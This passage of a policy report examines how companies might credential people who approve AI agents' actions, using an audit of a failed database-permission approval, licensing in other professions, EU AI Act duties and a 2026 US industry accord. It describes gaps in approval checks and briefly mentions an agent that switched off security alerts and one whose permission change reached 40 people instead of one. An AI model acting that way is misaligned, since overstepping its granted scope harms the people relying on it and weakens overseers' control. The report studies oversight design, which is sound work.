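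The company can record the approval screen without filming the approver. It can let Marsh see her own test results, use them only to decide what she may approve, and delete the details of each test once they are too old to support a credential. It has to keep the approval log longer, because the effects of a bad permission change can take months to appear. The testing still isn't anonymous, so anyone who approves dangerous actions has to accept some monitoring.

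### An approval that fails

On 14 October 2026, the agent proposes a change that will let one analyst read the billing table in the customer database. Marsh approves it at 17:52. In early November, the outside specialist audits a sample of approvals, including this one.

| Check | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Marsh signed in with her own account and security key | Pass |
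| Action | A permission change on the customer database, with no exclusion | Pass |
| Agent version | The agent was on version 4.2, installed on 9 October, and the credential covers 4.1 | Fail |
| Dates | The approval falls within the credential's dates, and nobody had suspended it | Pass |
| Workload | It was Marsh's fifth review of the day, and her limit is eight | Pass |
| Information | The screen showed the command and the agent's summary, but not who else would gain access through the role | Fail |

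The agent used a role that an entire department inherits, so 40 people gained access instead of one. None of them opened the table, and the company removed their access the same day. An auditor who checked only for harm would have passed this approval.

The company installed version 4.2 without arranging a retest, and its software checked the approver's name and the class of action but not the version. The person in charge of the agent has to correct both problems. The screen should have listed everyone who would gain access. Marsh is partly responsible too. Her role requires her to look up current permissions without relying on the agent, and the database has no record that she did so that afternoon.

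Because of the version failure, none of Marsh's approvals since the update had a valid credential behind it. At 20 changes a week, she has reviewed about 70 in that time, and the company has to have all those approvals re-examined. Passing a test on version 4.2 would be reassuring about her ability, but it wouldn't make the earlier approvals valid or undo any harm they caused.

### How four other fields license people

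Several professions already tie a person's permission to particular work, a particular place or a particular machine.

| Field | Who decides | What they assess | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery in US hospitals | The hospital's governing body, advised by its medical staff | The surgeon's qualifications and competence for each kind of operation | The appointment ends unless the hospital renews it after a new appraisal, and the hospital can restrict it earlier |
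| US nuclear reactor operators | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A written exam, a practical test that includes a simulator, and fitness for the job | The licence ends after six years if not renewed, or when the operator leaves the plant's employer |
| Air traffic controllers in the EU | A national authority, relying on qualified assessors | Practical skill at a particular unit and working position | Permission for the unit lasts at most three years and depends on recent practice |
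| Supervisors of driverless vehicles in Germany | The vehicle's keeper, who must appoint a suitable person | A technical qualification, a driving licence and reliability | There is no separate licence to expire, but a supervisor must keep meeting the requirements |

Hospital privileging is the closest match for the company's register. Federal rules require surgical departments in hospitals that treat Medicare patients to keep a roster of the operations each surgeon may perform. A licensed surgeon may still lack permission for a particular procedure, just as Marsh may approve permission changes but not supplier payments. Federal guidance recommends reappraising each surgeon at least every 24 months.

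The reactor rules, in Part 55 of the US federal energy regulations, deal best with lost practice. A licence covers only the plant and the controls it names. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before working alone again. Operators also take a practical test every year. The licence lasts six years, which would be far too long for someone approving an agent that changes every few months, but the rule for returning operators is easy to copy. An engineer back from long leave could review requests alongside a colleague for a week before deciding alone.

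Air traffic control shows how narrow a permission may need to be. Under the EU's 2015 licensing regulation, a controller needs a rating for a type of work, such as controlling aircraft near an airport, and a separate endorsement for the unit where they do it. A controller who moves to another unit has to earn a new endorsement because the airspace and procedures differ. A controller may not go more than 90 days without using an endorsement, and some units set a shorter limit. A company whose approvers switch from one agent to another could likewise require a separate endorsement for each agent.

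German law gives the supervisor of a driverless vehicle a job much like an approver's. When the vehicle can't continue alone, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor information about the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to release it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre chosen by the supervisor if it would endanger people. The qualifications set out in the 2022 ordinance are largely a technical degree or diploma, knowledge of the vehicle and a driving licence. These are weaker evidence of good judgement than a test in a reactor simulator, because a good engineer may still misjudge a busy junction on a screen.

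#### Employers who judge their own staff

The four fields differ most in who issues the permission. A hospital has a financial reason to be generous when it judges surgeons, because they bring it patients. The company has a financial reason to be generous to Marsh, because work stops if Marsh fails. Nuclear regulation avoids this conflict of interest because the plant trains its operators but a regulator licenses them. In air traffic control, assessors may not assess someone if anything could affect their objectivity.

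No regulator licenses people to approve agents' database changes, so the company would have to find its own outsider. That person would be most useful writing and scoring the seeded errors. The outsider also has a financial interest, since the company is their customer, but keeping the test cases and raw scores lets another auditor repeat the scoring.

An outside firm could also back its judgement with money. Bauer argues that a supplier of expert oversight can best show its ability by promising to pay if the oversight fails. Let v be the customer's loss and θ the chance that the customer can prove the failure. To cover the loss on average, the promised payment L must satisfy

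L ≥ v ÷ θ

If a bad permission change costs £50,000 and the company could prove the reviewer's failure half the time, the firm would have to promise £100,000. Better logs that raised the chance of proof to 80% would lower that amount to £62,500.

Courts may not enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. English courts can enforce one when the clause protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining professional skill as such an interest. The firm must also be able to pay, and Bauer notes that some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026. For now, an independent test is the more practical safeguard.

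#### Too few qualified people

A company that applies these rules honestly may find that only one person qualifies. If Marsh is away for 40 of 260 working days a year, the company has no approver for permission changes 15% of the time. If it had two approvers, each away for 40 days at unrelated times, both would be away on about six days a year. Illness and holidays tend to cluster, so the real figure would be higher.

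The second approver could be an outside specialist on call. Waiting for a qualified approver costs money, so the company may be tempted to lower the pass mark. The company had only one competent approver even before it introduced the credential, but the credential lets managers see the shortage and decide whether to train someone or use the agent less.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support those people. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

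The Act doesn't say how competent an overseer has to be, who should judge this, or how long a judgement lasts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that researchers still have to answer. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight:

- In a handover, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
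- In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it.
- In synergy, the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone.

An employee could be good at handovers but poor at detecting errors. Error detection is the essential skill for an approver, because the agent may give no sign that anything is wrong. An employer could comply with the wording of Article 26 and still test skill at handovers rather than error detection.

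The Act comes closest to requiring an approver's credential in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. With some exceptions, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The system's logs must identify the people who checked the result. For most other high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events but doesn't specifically require them to include the overseer's name.

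#### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The example company might not have to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. A table of common business agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents that screen job applications are high-risk. Agents that answer customers, write code or process invoices generally aren't, unless they contribute to something like a credit decision.

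The company's most dangerous action, changing database permissions, would therefore probably fall outside the rules on competent overseers. But the company would need a competent overseer if it used an agent to rank job applicants. The Act can apply to a British company if people in the EU use the system's output. Its categories depend largely on a system's purpose, not on what each action could damage, so a company that cares about the harm an agent could do can't simply adopt them.

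#### Guidance and standards

There is little official guidance on the people who oversee agents. Bauer reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. The draft was open for consultation until 23 June 2026. This rule helps to identify overseers who have no authority, but not to recognise competent ones. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

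Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a confidential working draft early in the year, with completion targeted for the last quarter of 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence their staff need and to keep evidence of it, but leaves the level of competence to them. A separate ISO/IEC project, 42105, deals specifically with human oversight.

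The record of agent versions may also matter legally. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A company with such an agent also couldn't say which version its approvers had qualified on.

Courts may examine these records before AI regulators do. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on product liability. According to Bauer, the directive requires disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A log showing what an approver saw could then help establish whether the product or the review failed.

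### The White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

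- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

In December, the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

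These commitments barely address reviewers' competence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions giving oversight staff sufficient power, which concerns their authority more than their skill. Duball, Mascellino and Stan describe no qualifications for the people who review an agent's actions or for the auditors. The January standards could include one, but nothing in these accounts requires it.

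The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. It covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, not the thousands of businesses whose staff approve what agents do. But an auditor at one of the six companies could still apply the approval test to that company's agents. If an agent switched off security alerts, as OpenAI's did, the auditor could ask who was entitled to approve such a change and what evidence showed that they understood it.

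### Responsibility without control

A credential could make an approver's position worse. If the company has certified that Marsh is competent, it can point to the certificate when something goes wrong and blame her. She would then be one of Passi and Singh's "moral crumple zones". They criticise OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT for assuring users that "you're always in control". They argue that this casts the user as responsible, although the user may have no practical way to follow what the agent is doing.

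Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Certifying more people wouldn't solve that, because even an approver with an excellent test score can't reliably prevent harm if a manager can overrule every rejection or the screen hides half of the command.

The record can protect the approver if it also binds the company. Marsh's entry limits her to eight reviews a day and one version of the agent. If she approves a harmful change in her fifteenth review of the day, the log shows that the company broke its own limit. If she uses her power to stop the agent and her manager restarts it, the log should also record the manager's name. This helps her only if she can see the record, so she should have her own copy and, after an incident, access to the log of her decisions. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure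 access to incident records and arrange independent reviews of failures. The company would have to extend that access to the approver, who may need it most.

Marsh also needs a safe way to decline. Under the European rules, air traffic controllers must not work when they doubt that they can do so safely. An approver who is tired, or who has never seen this kind of command, should be able to hand the request to someone else without proving that it is dangerous. If she does this often, the company may have to hire somebody else or narrow her credential, but it shouldn't treat each refusal as a fault.

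Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight that help divide responsibility. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns and redesign the system, and others enforce the rules. In the failed audit, Marsh belongs to the first group and is responsible for not looking up the role. The manager who installed version 4.2 without a retest belongs to the second. If the company disciplined Marsh and changed nothing else, the next approver would face the same incomplete screen, and the company would have no more evidence than it had for Marsh that this person could judge the new version.
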